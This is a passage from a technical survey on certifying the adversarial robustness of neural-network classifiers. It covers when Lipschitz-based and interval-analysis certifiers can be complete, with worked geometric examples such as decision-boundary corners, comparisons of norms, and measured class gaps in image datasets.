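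The multi-class construction of Béthune and colleagues has the same form as Leino's f′. Leino turned the construction into a statement about a certifier and a hypothesis class, so one can ask whether the same certifier is complete on a smaller class. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimising a suitable training loss recovers the signed distance up to a small offset.

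### The earlier theorem on global and local constants

The 2021 theorem of Leino and colleagues replaces local Lipschitz constants with one global constant on a finite set of points. It also uses a distance function, but this one measures the distance to a new boundary.

The proof divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, with one cell per point containing the inputs nearer to that point than to any other. The new boundary consists of the walls between cells whose points have different labels. Any input on such a wall is equally far from two differently labelled points, and no other point of the set is nearer. Those two points are more than 2ε apart, so the wall is more than ε from every point in the set.

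The new score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, divided by ε. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/ε and its absolute value is above 1 at each of the points, so the global Lipschitz check certifies them all.

This is enough for someone who only wants certificates on a particular dataset and doesn't mind where the boundary runs elsewhere.

### Data with a gap between the classes

Leino's theorem implies that 100% verified robust accuracy is possible on any dataset where inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart. For such a dataset, some Lipschitz function classifies every input correctly, and the check certifies every input at radius ε.

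To see this, let F give each input the class of the nearest data point. This classifier belongs to the Lipschitz class, because we can score each class by minus the distance to its nearest data point. Now take any data point x and any boundary point a. At a, two classes tie for nearest, at some distance r. At least one of them differs from the class of x, so let y be a data point of that class at distance r from a. No data point is closer to a than r, so r ≤ ‖x − a‖. The triangle inequality then gives

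2ε ≤ ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − a‖ + r ≤ 2‖x − a‖.

So x is at least ε from every boundary point, and f′ certifies it.

The gap is also necessary. If two data points with different labels are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint is less than ε from both, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both points.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) had proved a similar result with a different score in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For two classes, their score is the distance to the negative data minus the distance to the positive data, divided by 2ε. They state the result for local Lipschitz constants, but their bound on the slope holds everywhere, so the global check also certifies every data point for their function.

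The Lipschitz check on their function can still miss almost all of the robust region. Suppose the data are a positive point at (1, 0) and a negative point at (−1, 0), with ε = 1. The boundary is the vertical axis, so every input with |x₁| ≥ 1 is robust. The check on their score accepts an input only if its distances to the two data points differ by at least 2. Since the points are exactly 2 apart, this happens only on the two horizontal rays that start at the data points and lead away from the axis. The same check on the signed distance function, which here is x₁, accepts every robust input. Perfect verified robust accuracy on a dataset is therefore a much weaker property than exactness on a boundary.

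### Are real datasets separated?

Yang and colleagues measured the gap between classes in four image datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of the ImageNet classes). They measured distance in the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Gap needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
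|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN training figure excludes three of 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. Apart from these exceptions, every gap is larger than 2ε, so the corollary applies to all four training sets at these radii.

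Leino cites these measurements as evidence that perfect verified robust accuracy is possible at the usual radii, but works mainly with the Euclidean norm. The usual Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a gap of 0.282 between images with different labels. The published maximum-norm distance of 0.212 guarantees a Euclidean distance of only 0.212, so it doesn't prove that the gap is large enough. A violation is unlikely, though, because it would require two near-duplicate images with different labels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so two images less than 0.282 apart would typically differ by only about one of the 255 brightness steps in each value.

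It is less clear whether the measurements hold for new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution. They argue that nearly identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, are less optimistic because an image may not determine its label. For example, a picture that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier then makes some errors, and requiring robustness adds more, because each input must share a label with its whole neighbourhood. They estimate this uncertainty and use it to derive an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10. The best certified training result in their comparison was 62.84%.

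This limit cannot apply to a fixed set of labelled images with a sufficient gap, because the corollary guarantees a function that reaches 100% on such a set. It applies to new images drawn from a distribution in which the classes overlap, and it depends on how well one can estimate that overlap from a sample with one label per image.

A dataset can also have a wide gap and still be impossible to learn from. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs such a dataset for any number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each randomly 1 or −1, and a fixed table assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign gives the label.

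Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first 22 coordinates, so a perfectly certifiable function exists for any radius up to 1. A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is also perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier has to encode the table that maps the first 22 coordinates to labels, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of its entries. Averaged over all possible tables, no learning algorithm exceeds 51% robust accuracy, which is barely better than guessing.

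Prach and Lampert find a milder version of the random-table problem in real images. Networks with Lipschitz constant 1 could fit their training images robustly but did much worse on new images. More training data reliably helped.

### What the theorem assumes

Leino assumes that the certifier has the exact Lipschitz constant. We know the constant of f′ is 1 because we constructed f′ as a distance, but a program that receives only a network's weights has to compute a bound. If its bound is three times the true constant, the check accepts only inputs at least 3ε from the boundary, even when the network computes the distance exactly.

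A bound that is too low is worse, because the check can then certify inputs that are not robust. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that power iteration, the method Leino and colleagues used in 2021, does not guarantee a sound bound. Power iteration repeatedly refines an estimate of how far each layer can stretch its input, and the estimate approaches the true value from below. Leino and colleagues ran it until the values settled, which should leave little error but does not prove that the bound is sound. The 2025 certifier instead computes a provably sound bound after training.

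The proof also assumes that the straight segment between any two inputs stays inside the input space, which is true of the whole space and of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) states that the signed distance has constant 1 whenever some path connects any two inputs, but this condition is too weak. In that paper, the signed distance at an input is, up to sign, the distance to the nearest input of the other class. In a U-shaped space whose tips belong to different classes and are 1 apart, the signed distance is 1 at one tip and −1 at the other, so it changes by 2 over a distance of 1.

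Finally, the hypothesis class must contain the distance function. The class of all Lipschitz functions does, but a network of fixed size can express only some of them and may be unable to represent a robust boundary. Von Berg and colleagues prove that a classifier needs about n · d parameters to fit n training examples of d input dimensions almost perfectly and keep them, on average, far from its boundary. The result holds under assumptions about the data that include some label noise. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n · d is roughly 150 million, though fewer parameters may be needed if the images effectively vary in fewer dimensions.

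Besides size, the shape of the network's output is an obstacle. Near a corner in a boundary made of straight pieces, the Euclidean distance to the boundary can be curved, but the output of any finite ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so it cannot match a curved distance exactly.

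## Why do piecewise-linear networks prevent exact certification?

A piecewise-linear network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. Examples include ReLU networks and networks with MinMax activations, which sort the values of paired neurons. Their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at corners. Inputs at a fixed Euclidean distance from a corner form an arc, while inputs with a fixed margin form straight pieces, so the Lipschitz check cannot accept all the robust inputs and no others. Leino proves this for every piecewise-linear implementation of such a boundary, however large. The proof depends on the Euclidean norm and does not rule out a close approximation.

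### One corner

Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 where max(x₁, x₂) is positive and class 2 where it is negative. Class 2 then occupies the quadrant where both coordinates are negative, and the decision boundary has a right-angled corner at (0, 0). The simplest score difference is max(x₁, x₂) itself, which has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1 because it always equals one of the two coordinates.

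At (3, 4) the margin is 4, so the check guarantees a radius of 4. The nearest boundary point is the corner, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away. For a radius of 4.5, the check therefore rejects this input even though it is robust at that radius. In the other three quadrants the margin equals the distance to the boundary, so the check is exact there.

This score has slope 1 everywhere except on the diagonal, where its two linear pieces meet. That kink runs through the corner, so Brau and colleagues' result for smooth scores with slope 1 doesn't apply.

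For ε = 1, the robust inputs in the positive quadrant are those on or outside a quarter circle of radius 1. The check accepts only inputs with a coordinate of at least 1, so it rejects every input inside the unit square next to the corner. The quarter disc fills π/4, or about 79%, of that square. The other 21% consists of robust inputs that the check fails to certify, such as (0.8, 0.8), which is 1.13 from the boundary.

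Sharper corners make this worse. If class 2 fills a wedge with angle α and the level curves run parallel to its sides, the farthest rejected input is ε/sin(α/2) from the boundary. This distance is 1.41ε for a right angle and 3.86ε for 30°. As α approaches 180°, the boundary straightens and the loss disappears.

The problem arises only with two or more input dimensions. On a line, a decision boundary is a set of separate points, and the distance to the nearest one is piecewise linear. The Lipschitz check is therefore complete on piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

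### Why no other piecewise-linear score works

Another score with the same boundary as max(x₁, x₂) might allow better certification, so a proof of incompleteness has to cover every score with that boundary. Leino does this by considering the certified frontier, the edge of the certified region. A certifier is piecewise-linear limited if its certified frontier is piecewise linear on every piecewise-linear network.

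By Leino's Theorem 1, every certifier with this limitation is incomplete on the class of piecewise-linear networks. The proof uses the corner above, which a network in the class can have as its boundary because max(x₁, x₂) is piecewise linear. Any f′ in the class is also piecewise linear, so the certifier's frontier on f′ consists of finitely many straight pieces. The edge of the robust region contains a quarter circle, which finitely many straight pieces cannot form, so the certified region differs from the robust region for every f′.

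(Formally, Leino defines the frontier as the inputs that the certifier accepts at ε but at no larger radius. Under that definition, a certifier could match the robust region at ε and still have a different frontier, because its frontier also depends on what it does at larger radii. Taking the frontier to be the geometric edge of the region closes this gap.)

Proposition 3 shows that the Lipschitz check has the limitation. The margin of a piecewise-linear network is the difference between its two highest scores, so it is also piecewise linear. The check accepts an input when the margin is at least εK, where K is fixed. Within each linear region of the margin, this condition is a linear inequality, so the accepted inputs there form a shape with flat sides. There are finitely many regions, so the whole frontier is piecewise linear.

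Corollary 4 combines the two results to show that the Lipschitz check is incomplete on piecewise-linear networks. At every radius, the check fails to certify some robust inputs for this boundary, even when K is the exact Lipschitz constant.

### Exact local constants do not help

Replacing K with the local Lipschitz constant K_ε(x), the steepest slope within distance ε of x, can only enlarge the certified region. It can also give that region curved edges, because K_ε(x) jumps when the ball around x first touches a steeper piece, and the inputs at distance ε from a corner of that piece form an arc. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't cover the local check. Leino proves in Theorem 5 that this check is also incomplete on piecewise-linear networks, even with the exact value of K_ε(x).

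Suppose that, for some piecewise-linear score, the local check accepts every input x on the quarter circle of radius ε around the same corner. Acceptance requires the margin at x to be at least ε · K_ε(x). The margin also cannot exceed this value, because it falls to zero at the corner, a distance ε away. So the margin equals ε · K_ε(x) all along the arc.

Suppose first that K_ε(x) varies along the arc. A piecewise-linear score has only finitely many slopes, so the local constant can change only in jumps, whereas the margin changes continuously. For example, let ε = 1 and suppose the constant jumps from 1 to 1.5. The margin is at most 1 just before the jump, so it is at most about 1 just after. The guaranteed radius is then at most about 1/1.5 = 0.67, so the check rejects an input that is robust at radius 1.

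K_ε(x) can be the same along the whole arc and still differ from the global constant, because the network may be steeper far from the arc. For example, the score max(x₁, x₂) + 3 · max(0, max(x₁, x₂) − 10) has a local constant of 1 along the arc of radius 1, but a global constant of 4. Leino's conclusion that the two must be equal, so that Corollary 4 applies, therefore doesn't follow.

The theorem is still true, and a short argument repairs the proof. Let κ be the common value of the local constant, so the margin is εκ everywhere on the arc. Since there are finitely many linear pieces, one of them contains two inputs on the arc and the chord between them. The margin is linear along the chord and equals εκ at both ends, so it also equals εκ at the midpoint. But the midpoint's distance r from the corner is less than ε. The margin falls from εκ to zero between the midpoint and the corner, so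 its average slope there is εκ/r, which exceeds κ. This segment lies within ε of an input on the arc, which contradicts the assumption that the local constant at that input is κ.

Leino adds that training methods based on local constants reach similar verified robust accuracy to those based on a global constant, but certify much more slowly.

### Corners in many dimensions

Leino estimates the size of the loss with a thought experiment in which d perpendicular flat surfaces meet at a corner. In the notation above, the boundary is where the largest of x₁, …, x_d is zero. With the simplest score, the check rejects every input in the cube where all coordinates lie between 0 and ε. The inputs in the cube that really are not robust are those within ε of the corner, and they make up a fraction

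π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · 2^d)

of its volume. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, so for d = 10 the fraction is π⁵/(5! · 2¹⁰), or about 0.25%.

| Dimensions | Share of the cube that is not robust | Distance from the boundary to the cube's far corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 1.41ε |
| 3 | 52.4% | 1.73ε |
| 5 | 16.4% | 2.24ε |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.16ε |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 4.47ε |

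In 10 dimensions, more than 99.7% of the cube therefore consists of robust inputs that the check rejects. The far corner of the cube is √d · ε from the boundary, so the check can reject an input that is several times more robust than required. A typical input in the cube is about √(d/3) · ε from the boundary, because the square of a coordinate chosen uniformly between 0 and ε averages ε²/3.

These percentages are for a cube and may not hold for a dataset. The distance to this boundary depends only on the positive coordinates, so the problem is two-dimensional for an input with two positive coordinates, even if d is 1,000. Perhaps few or no images lie near a corner where many surfaces meet at right angles. The calculation also assumes the simplest score, and a better implementation can make the rejected part much smaller, though never empty.

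### The obstacle disappears under the maximum norm

Leino's Theorem 1 doesn't specify a norm, but its proof uses Euclidean distance. Under the maximum norm, the distance from (3, 4) to the corner is the larger of the two coordinate differences, 4, which equals the margin. The distance to the boundary is |max(x₁, x₂)| at every input, and the score's Lipschitz constant in this norm is 1, so the check on the simplest score is exact at every input and radius.

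The maximum-norm distance from an input x to the decision boundary of any piecewise-linear network is also a piecewise-linear function of x. The boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces. The distance from x to one piece is the smallest t for which some point of the piece differs from x by at most t in each coordinate. Finding t is a linear program whose optimal value is piecewise linear in x. The distance to the whole boundary is the smallest of these distances, so it is piecewise linear too. In this norm, the distance-based implementation from Leino's proof for Lipschitz functions is therefore piecewise linear, and the Lipschitz check is complete on the class of all piecewise-linear functions.

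This argument works for any polyhedral norm, meaning a norm whose unit ball has finitely many flat sides. *Algebraic Distance Optimization in Polyhedral Norms* (2026) gives the example of the maximum norm in the plane, whose unit ball is a square. If any part of the unit ball is curved, a sufficiently sharp corner facing that part produces a curved edge in the robust region, which again prevents exact certification.

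Completeness here requires networks of unlimited size, but not unlimited depth. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute every piecewise-linear function exactly if it is wide enough. So under the maximum norm, the Lipschitz check with the exact constant is complete on ReLU networks with two hidden layers and unrestricted width.

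Certification is still not easy, because unless P = NP, the certifiable implementation of some networks must be slow to find or very large. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the exact maximum-norm distance for a ReLU network is the solution of a mixed-integer linear program, and that solvers for these programs scale poorly.

Research on networks designed for the maximum norm supports the geometric argument. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual neuron with one that outputs the maximum-norm distance between its input and a stored vector, plus a bias. Each neuron has Lipschitz constant 1 in this norm, and so does any network built from them. The paper proves that on a bounded domain such networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant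 1 as closely as desired, including the signed distance to any boundary.

In a follow-up, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show that a single distance neuron computes the maximum of its inputs exactly on a bounded domain. For example, if both coordinates are above −10, we can set w = (−10, −10) and b = −10. At (3, 4), the ℓ∞ distance to w is 14, and subtracting 10 gives 4. One neuron can therefore implement the corner and be certified exactly.

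The 2022 paper also shows that an ordinary network can fail on this corner for a reason unrelated to the geometry. Suppose each layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in the maximum norm, and the activation acts on one neuron at a time, as a ReLU does. On the unit square, every such network differs from max(x₁, x₂) by at least 1/4 somewhere, regardless of its size. For comparison, always answering 1/2 gives a largest error of 1/2. A ReLU network can compute the function exactly, but only if its layers have larger constants. The program bounds K by multiplying these constants, which overstates K and makes the certificate loose.

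Trained distance networks also leave some room for improvement. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the 2021 network by Zhang and colleagues classified 37.46% of test images correctly under attack, but only 33.30% had certificates. The gap of about 4 percentage points may include both robust images that the check rejected and images for which the attack missed an adversarial example.

### How close can a piecewise-linear score come in the Euclidean norm?

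In the corner example, one more linear piece repairs the certificate at (3, 4). The score

max(x₁, x₂, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

has the same decision boundary as before, and its Lipschitz constant is still 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. At (3, 4) the new term equals 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is the true distance.

Each added piece of this kind makes the check exact in one direction from the corner and improves it in nearby directions. If the directions are evenly spaced between the two axes, with an angle θ between adjacent ones, the guaranteed radius is at least cos(θ/2) times the true distance. With only the two original pieces, θ is 90° and the worst case is 71% of the true distance. A third piece along the diagonal raises this to 92%, and ten pieces raise it to 99.6%, but no finite number reaches 100% in every direction.

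Polyhedral norms extend this to every piecewise-linear boundary. Let N be a polyhedral norm whose value for every vector is between 1 − η and 1 times its Euclidean length, for some small η. In the plane, a norm whose unit ball is a regular 24-sided polygon achieves η below 1%. If the score is the distance to the boundary measured with N, then by the argument for the maximum norm it is piecewise linear and leaves the boundary unchanged. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most 1 because N never exceeds Euclidean length, so the check guarantees at least 1 − η times the true Euclidean radius at every input.

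On piecewise-linear functions, the Lipschitz check therefore satisfies the tolerant version of the definition, which requires certificates only for inputs that are robust at radius (1 + γ)ε. This holds for every γ > 0, and Corollary 4 rules out only γ = 0.

A program can also confirm the constant of such a score. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2020), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, study networks that sort neurons in groups, called MinMax networks when the groups have size two. They limit the weights of each layer so that the whole network has a Euclidean constant of at most 1. Under these limits, MinMax networks can still exactly represent every piecewise-linear function with constant 1. For two classes, a MinMax network can therefore implement the near-exact score above, and its constant can be checked from its weights.

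### The cost of rounding a corner

The number of linear pieces needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. If a score is the largest of several linear functions, each with slope 1, then guaranteeing 99% of the true distance in a given direction from the corner requires a function whose gradient points within about 8° of that direction. Each function therefore covers only a small patch of the sphere of directions. Dividing the area to be covered by the area of one patch shows that a corner in d dimensions needs at least 3.54^(d−1) functions, or about 88,000 for d = 10.

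Geometers have studied this problem as approximating a ball by a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Hoehner, Schütt and Werner (2025), in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes*, prove that a polytope with M faces that encloses a d-dimensional ball has excess volume of at least c·M^(−2/(d−1)), where c depends on d. At this rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes about 23 times as many faces. Kur (2017), in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes*, shows that polytopes with exponentially many faces achieve errors of this order.

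However, a deep network can have far more linear pieces than neurons. *Extended Formulations in Mixed Integer Conic Quadratic Programming* (2015) describes a construction by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski that uses the same idea in optimisation. The construction splits the coordinates into pairs, approximates the Euclidean length of each pair, then pairs up the results and repeats. With 1,024 coordinates, this takes ten rounds and 1,023 two-dimensional lengths. Nineteen linear functions are enough to approximate each length to within 0.1%, so the errors add up to about 1% over the ten rounds. The whole calculation uses about 19,400 linear functions, not an exponential number.

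This works for the corner because the distance to the boundary on class 1's side is the Euclidean length of the vector of positive parts, max(0, xᵢ). A network can compute those with one layer of ReLUs and then apply the pairing scheme. A deep network can therefore handle a single corner in many dimensions with a manageable number of neurons, though training would still have to produce something like this construction. Leino's separate concern is that a boundary may have many corners, each of which may need its own neurons to round the level curves near it.

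### Leino's experiment with 2, 20 and 200 neurons

Leino used a synthetic two-dimensional dataset built around the same corner to test how much extra width training needs. Every data point is at least ε from the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0, and the points outside the corner follow its rounded robust frontier. A hand-built network with two MinMax neurons computes max(x₁, x₂) and classifies every point robustly, but the Lipschitz check rejects some points in the positive quadrant.

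Leino then trained three networks with one hidden layer of 2, 20 and 200 MinMax neurons, respectively. The training loss included the Lipschitz check, with ε rising to 0.5 over the first half of 64 passes through the data. The network with 20 neurons had higher verified robust accuracy than the hand-built one, but its level curves still did not follow the data closely. Only the network with 200 neurons, 100 times the minimal width, came close to 100%.

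The two smaller networks learned a blunter corner, which leaves fewer robust inputs uncertified but fits the data less well. Leino therefore suggests that the limits of piecewise linearity may partly show up as lower accuracy, and not only as uncertified robust inputs. This would fit the observation that certified training usually lowers plain accuracy.

The experiment included no network with between 20 and 200 neurons, so the smallest sufficient factor may be smaller than 100. The largest network also learned a somewhat different boundary, so the factor doesn't measure how much larger a network must be to certify the original one. The dataset allows a different boundary because, along the diagonal, the nearest robust inputs on the two sides of the corner are about 2.4ε apart, and certification needs only 2ε.

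In fact, a score with only three linear pieces can certify the whole dataset:

max(x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + 0.4ε).

Each piece has slope 1, so K = 1. Every class 2 point has both coordinates at or below −ε, so the first two terms are at most −ε and the third is at most −1.41ε + 0.4ε = −1.01ε. A class 1 point with a coordinate of at least ε has a score of at least ε. Any other class 1 point lies in the positive quadrant at least ε from the corner, where the third term is at least 0.71ε + 0.4ε = 1.11ε. The margin is therefore at least ε at every data point, so verified robust accuracy is 100% with the exact constant. A straight cut across the corner of the boundary is enough to achieve this, without smooth curves.

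The networks in the experiment could not compute this score exactly because they had only one hidden layer. In such a network, every crease where the slope changes runs in a straight line across the whole input space, but the three-piece score has creases that meet in a Y shape and stop there. Brunck and colleagues cite a general result that one hidden ReLU layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, but two can. A wide single layer can still approximate the maximum on a bounded region, so some of the extra width may have made up for missing depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar pattern on other toy functions, where networks that sort pairs of neurons needed several layers and those that sort a whole layer needed only two.

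The way a program bounds K may also matter. For the obvious two-layer MinMax network that computes the three-piece score, multiplying the usual matrix norms of the layers gives K = √2, which is too large to certify all the data. Tanielian and colleagues instead use weight limits that measure the first layer by its steepest neuron, which gives the exact value, K = 1, for the same network.

The experiment shows that a network can have enough neurons to represent a perfectly robust boundary but too few to certify its robustness with the given architecture and training method. We cannot infer from it how much extra width an image classifier needs, because that depends on the network's depth, how many corners its boundary has near the data and how sharp those corners are.

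Adding neurons may also help less on new inputs than on the training set. As Leino points out, rounding a corner of a level curve lowers the training loss only if the corner is near a training input. A test input near a different corner may be classified correctly and robustly but still get no certificate.

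## Do other kinds of certifier have the same limits?

Other kinds of certifier have different limits. On ReLU networks, interval analysis fails even at the maximum-norm corner that the Lipschitz check handles exactly. Convex relaxations do better when they treat more neurons together. Another method is exact even at Euclidean corners, but it requires rewriting the network as minima and maxima of linear functions, and there may be very many of these. Randomized smoothing certifies a smoothed classifier rather than the original one.

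### Three points that interval analysis cannot fully certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, study three data points on a line: −2 and 2 with label −1, and 0 with label 1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1 around each point. The score 1 − |x| achieves this, since it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. But there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can prove robustness at every one of these radii.

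The obvious network computes |x| with two ReLUs, as in the earlier example of 1.5 − |x|. On the interval from −r to r, interval analysis therefore puts the lowest score at 1 − 2r and certifies the point 0 only for radii below 0.5. Steeper sides help. The score

1 − 10 · max(0, x − 0.9) − 10 · max(0, −x − 0.9)

has the same boundary, and interval analysis certifies 0 for every radius below 0.95. Even steeper sides bring the limit closer to 1, but by the theorem no network reaches it.

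To see why, suppose some network did. Its score would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, some box strictly between them has interval bounds that include that output. So some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) has bounds that include 0. Enlarging an interval never tightens its bounds, so the analysis also fails on [−r, r] for some r < 1.

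The loss comes from addition. Suppose the network's last step adds u and v, and the sum is 0 at both −1 and 1. If u equals p at −1 and q at 1, then v equals −p and −q. The halfway values (p + q)/2 and −(p + q)/2 also add up to 0. Both u and v are continuous, so each reaches its halfway value somewhere strictly between −1 and 1, though perhaps at different inputs. Interval analysis doesn't track which values occur together, so on any box containing both inputs it has to allow for a sum of 0. (If p = q, the argument moves one step back in the network.)

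For 1 − |x|, we can take u = 1 − max(0, x) and v = −max(0, −x). u reaches its halfway value of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and v reaches its halfway value of −0.5 at x = −0.5, so the obvious network is certified only up to radius 0.5.

### One hidden layer is much weaker

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. Their points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1, and the network's score must equal the label at each point. For any α up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer allows interval analysis to certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points at radius α, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The limit starts at 9 points for α = 0.5 and at 25 points for α = 0.1.

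The score has to alternate between rising and falling, and each change of direction changes its slope by at least 2. In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x. By the end of the row, many neurons are on, with large slopes that mostly cancel. Interval analysis adds up the absolute values of these slopes, which don't cancel, so its error grows with the number of points.

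The Lipschitz check does not have this problem. Joining the scores with straight lines gives a zigzag, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. The zigzag's slope is always 1 or −1, so its Lipschitz constant K is 1. With this constant, the check certifies every point at every radius below 1, however many points there are.

A second hidden layer rescues interval analysis because it can flatten the score after each change. The function

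1 − max(0, 1 − k · max(0, x − t))

rises from 0 to 1 just after t and then stays at 1. Baader and colleagues show that interval analysis is exact on such a step. Adding and subtracting steep steps, one for each boundary point, gives a score that is 1 or −1 almost everywhere. The bounds are exact on any box that touches at most one slope, so interval analysis can certify any number of alternating points at any chosen radius below 1.

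For a fixed ε, the same construction certifies every robust input for any boundary on the line, unless two neighbouring boundary points are exactly 2ε apart. If they are more than 2ε apart, we can make the steps so steep that a box of radius ε between them never touches both slopes. If they are less than 2ε apart, no input between them is robust.

### A corner defeats interval analysis at every radius

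In two dimensions, failure doesn't require such an exact fit. The corner from the previous section has class 1 where max(x₁, x₂) is positive. The points (−2ε, 0) and (0, −2ε) lie on its boundary, so every ReLU implementation has a score of zero at both. The theorem on equal outputs also holds in higher dimensions, so some box strictly inside the square [−2ε, 0]² has bounds that include zero.

The centre of that square, (−ε, −ε), is exactly ε from the boundary in the maximum norm, so no perturbation smaller than ε changes its class. Interval analysis cannot prove this on any ReLU implementation. Since the argument works for every ε, interval analysis is incomplete on ReLU networks in Leino's sense at every radius. The Lipschitz check on the score max(x₁, x₂), using the exact constant, does certify this input.

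The precision of interval analysis depends on the network's building blocks. If a neuron outputs the maximum of two inputs, interval analysis can bound max(x₁, x₂) exactly over every box by taking the larger of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. A ReLU network has to compute the maximum as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the resulting bounds can be loose because interval analysis treats the two occurrences of x₂ as unrelated.

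Mirman and colleagues likewise note that their theorems do not apply to activations that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. In their preliminary experiments, however, replacing ReLUs with such activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

### Why interval analysis can still come arbitrarily close

An earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) seems to contradict these results. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any error δ > 0, they construct a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within δ of the function's true range there. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other common activations, including sigmoid and tanh.

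The two results are compatible because δ has to be positive. The true minimum of 1 − |x| on the interval from −r to r is 1 − r, so the approximating network's lower bound may be as low as 1 − r − δ. That is enough to certify every radius below 1 − δ, but not every radius below 1.

Wang and colleagues build their network from functions that are close to 1 inside a chosen box and close to 0 away from it, each made by combining steep steps. Ordinary approximation proofs divide the input space into small cells and add up one such function per cell. This fails for interval analysis because a large input box overlaps many cells, and their errors accumulate.

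The solution, from the 2020 paper, is to cut the target function into thin slices by height. On a given box, the slices below the function's minimum are fully on and those above its maximum are fully off, and interval analysis bounds both kinds almost exactly. Its bounds are loose only for the slices in between, which the function's true range covers anyway.

An approximating network can still misclassify inputs very near the boundary, which Leino's definition does not allow. We can repair this for two classes on a bounded domain. Let g be a ReLU score for the classifier, and let N be a network that approximates the signed maximum-norm distance to its boundary with error δ on every box. Then define

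h = max(0, N − 2δ) − max(0, −N − 2δ) + c · g

for a small positive c. The first two terms are zero near the boundary and have the correct sign wherever they are not zero, so h makes the same predictions as g.

If a class 1 input is at least (1 + γ)ε from the boundary, the signed distance is at least γε throughout the box of radius ε around it. Interval analysis therefore gives N a lower bound of at least γε − δ on that box. The lower bound for h is then at least γε − 3δ, minus c times a fixed bound on g, which is positive if δ and c are small enough. The argument for class 2 is the same with the signs reversed. Interval analysis thus satisfies the tolerant version of Leino's definition for every γ > 0, as the Lipschitz check does in the Euclidean norm.

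This weakens the case for Mirman and colleagues' impossibility theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified training. The theorem for general networks concerns data points that are only just as far apart as the radius requires. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as a radius of 8/255 requires. Some ReLU network therefore classifies all the training images correctly and allows interval analysis to certify every one, although the known constructions are exponentially large. The low accuracy must have other causes, such as limited network size, the difficulty of training or poor performance on new images.

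### Relaxations that treat each neuron separately

Baader and colleagues study which functions of one variable can be expressed by a ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every interval. DeepPoly, a widely used relaxation, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over its input interval, and the lower line is either zero or the ReLU's input. The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines at once. The table gives their results for piecewise-linear functions.

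| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly, with the same lower line for every ReLU | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons in a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

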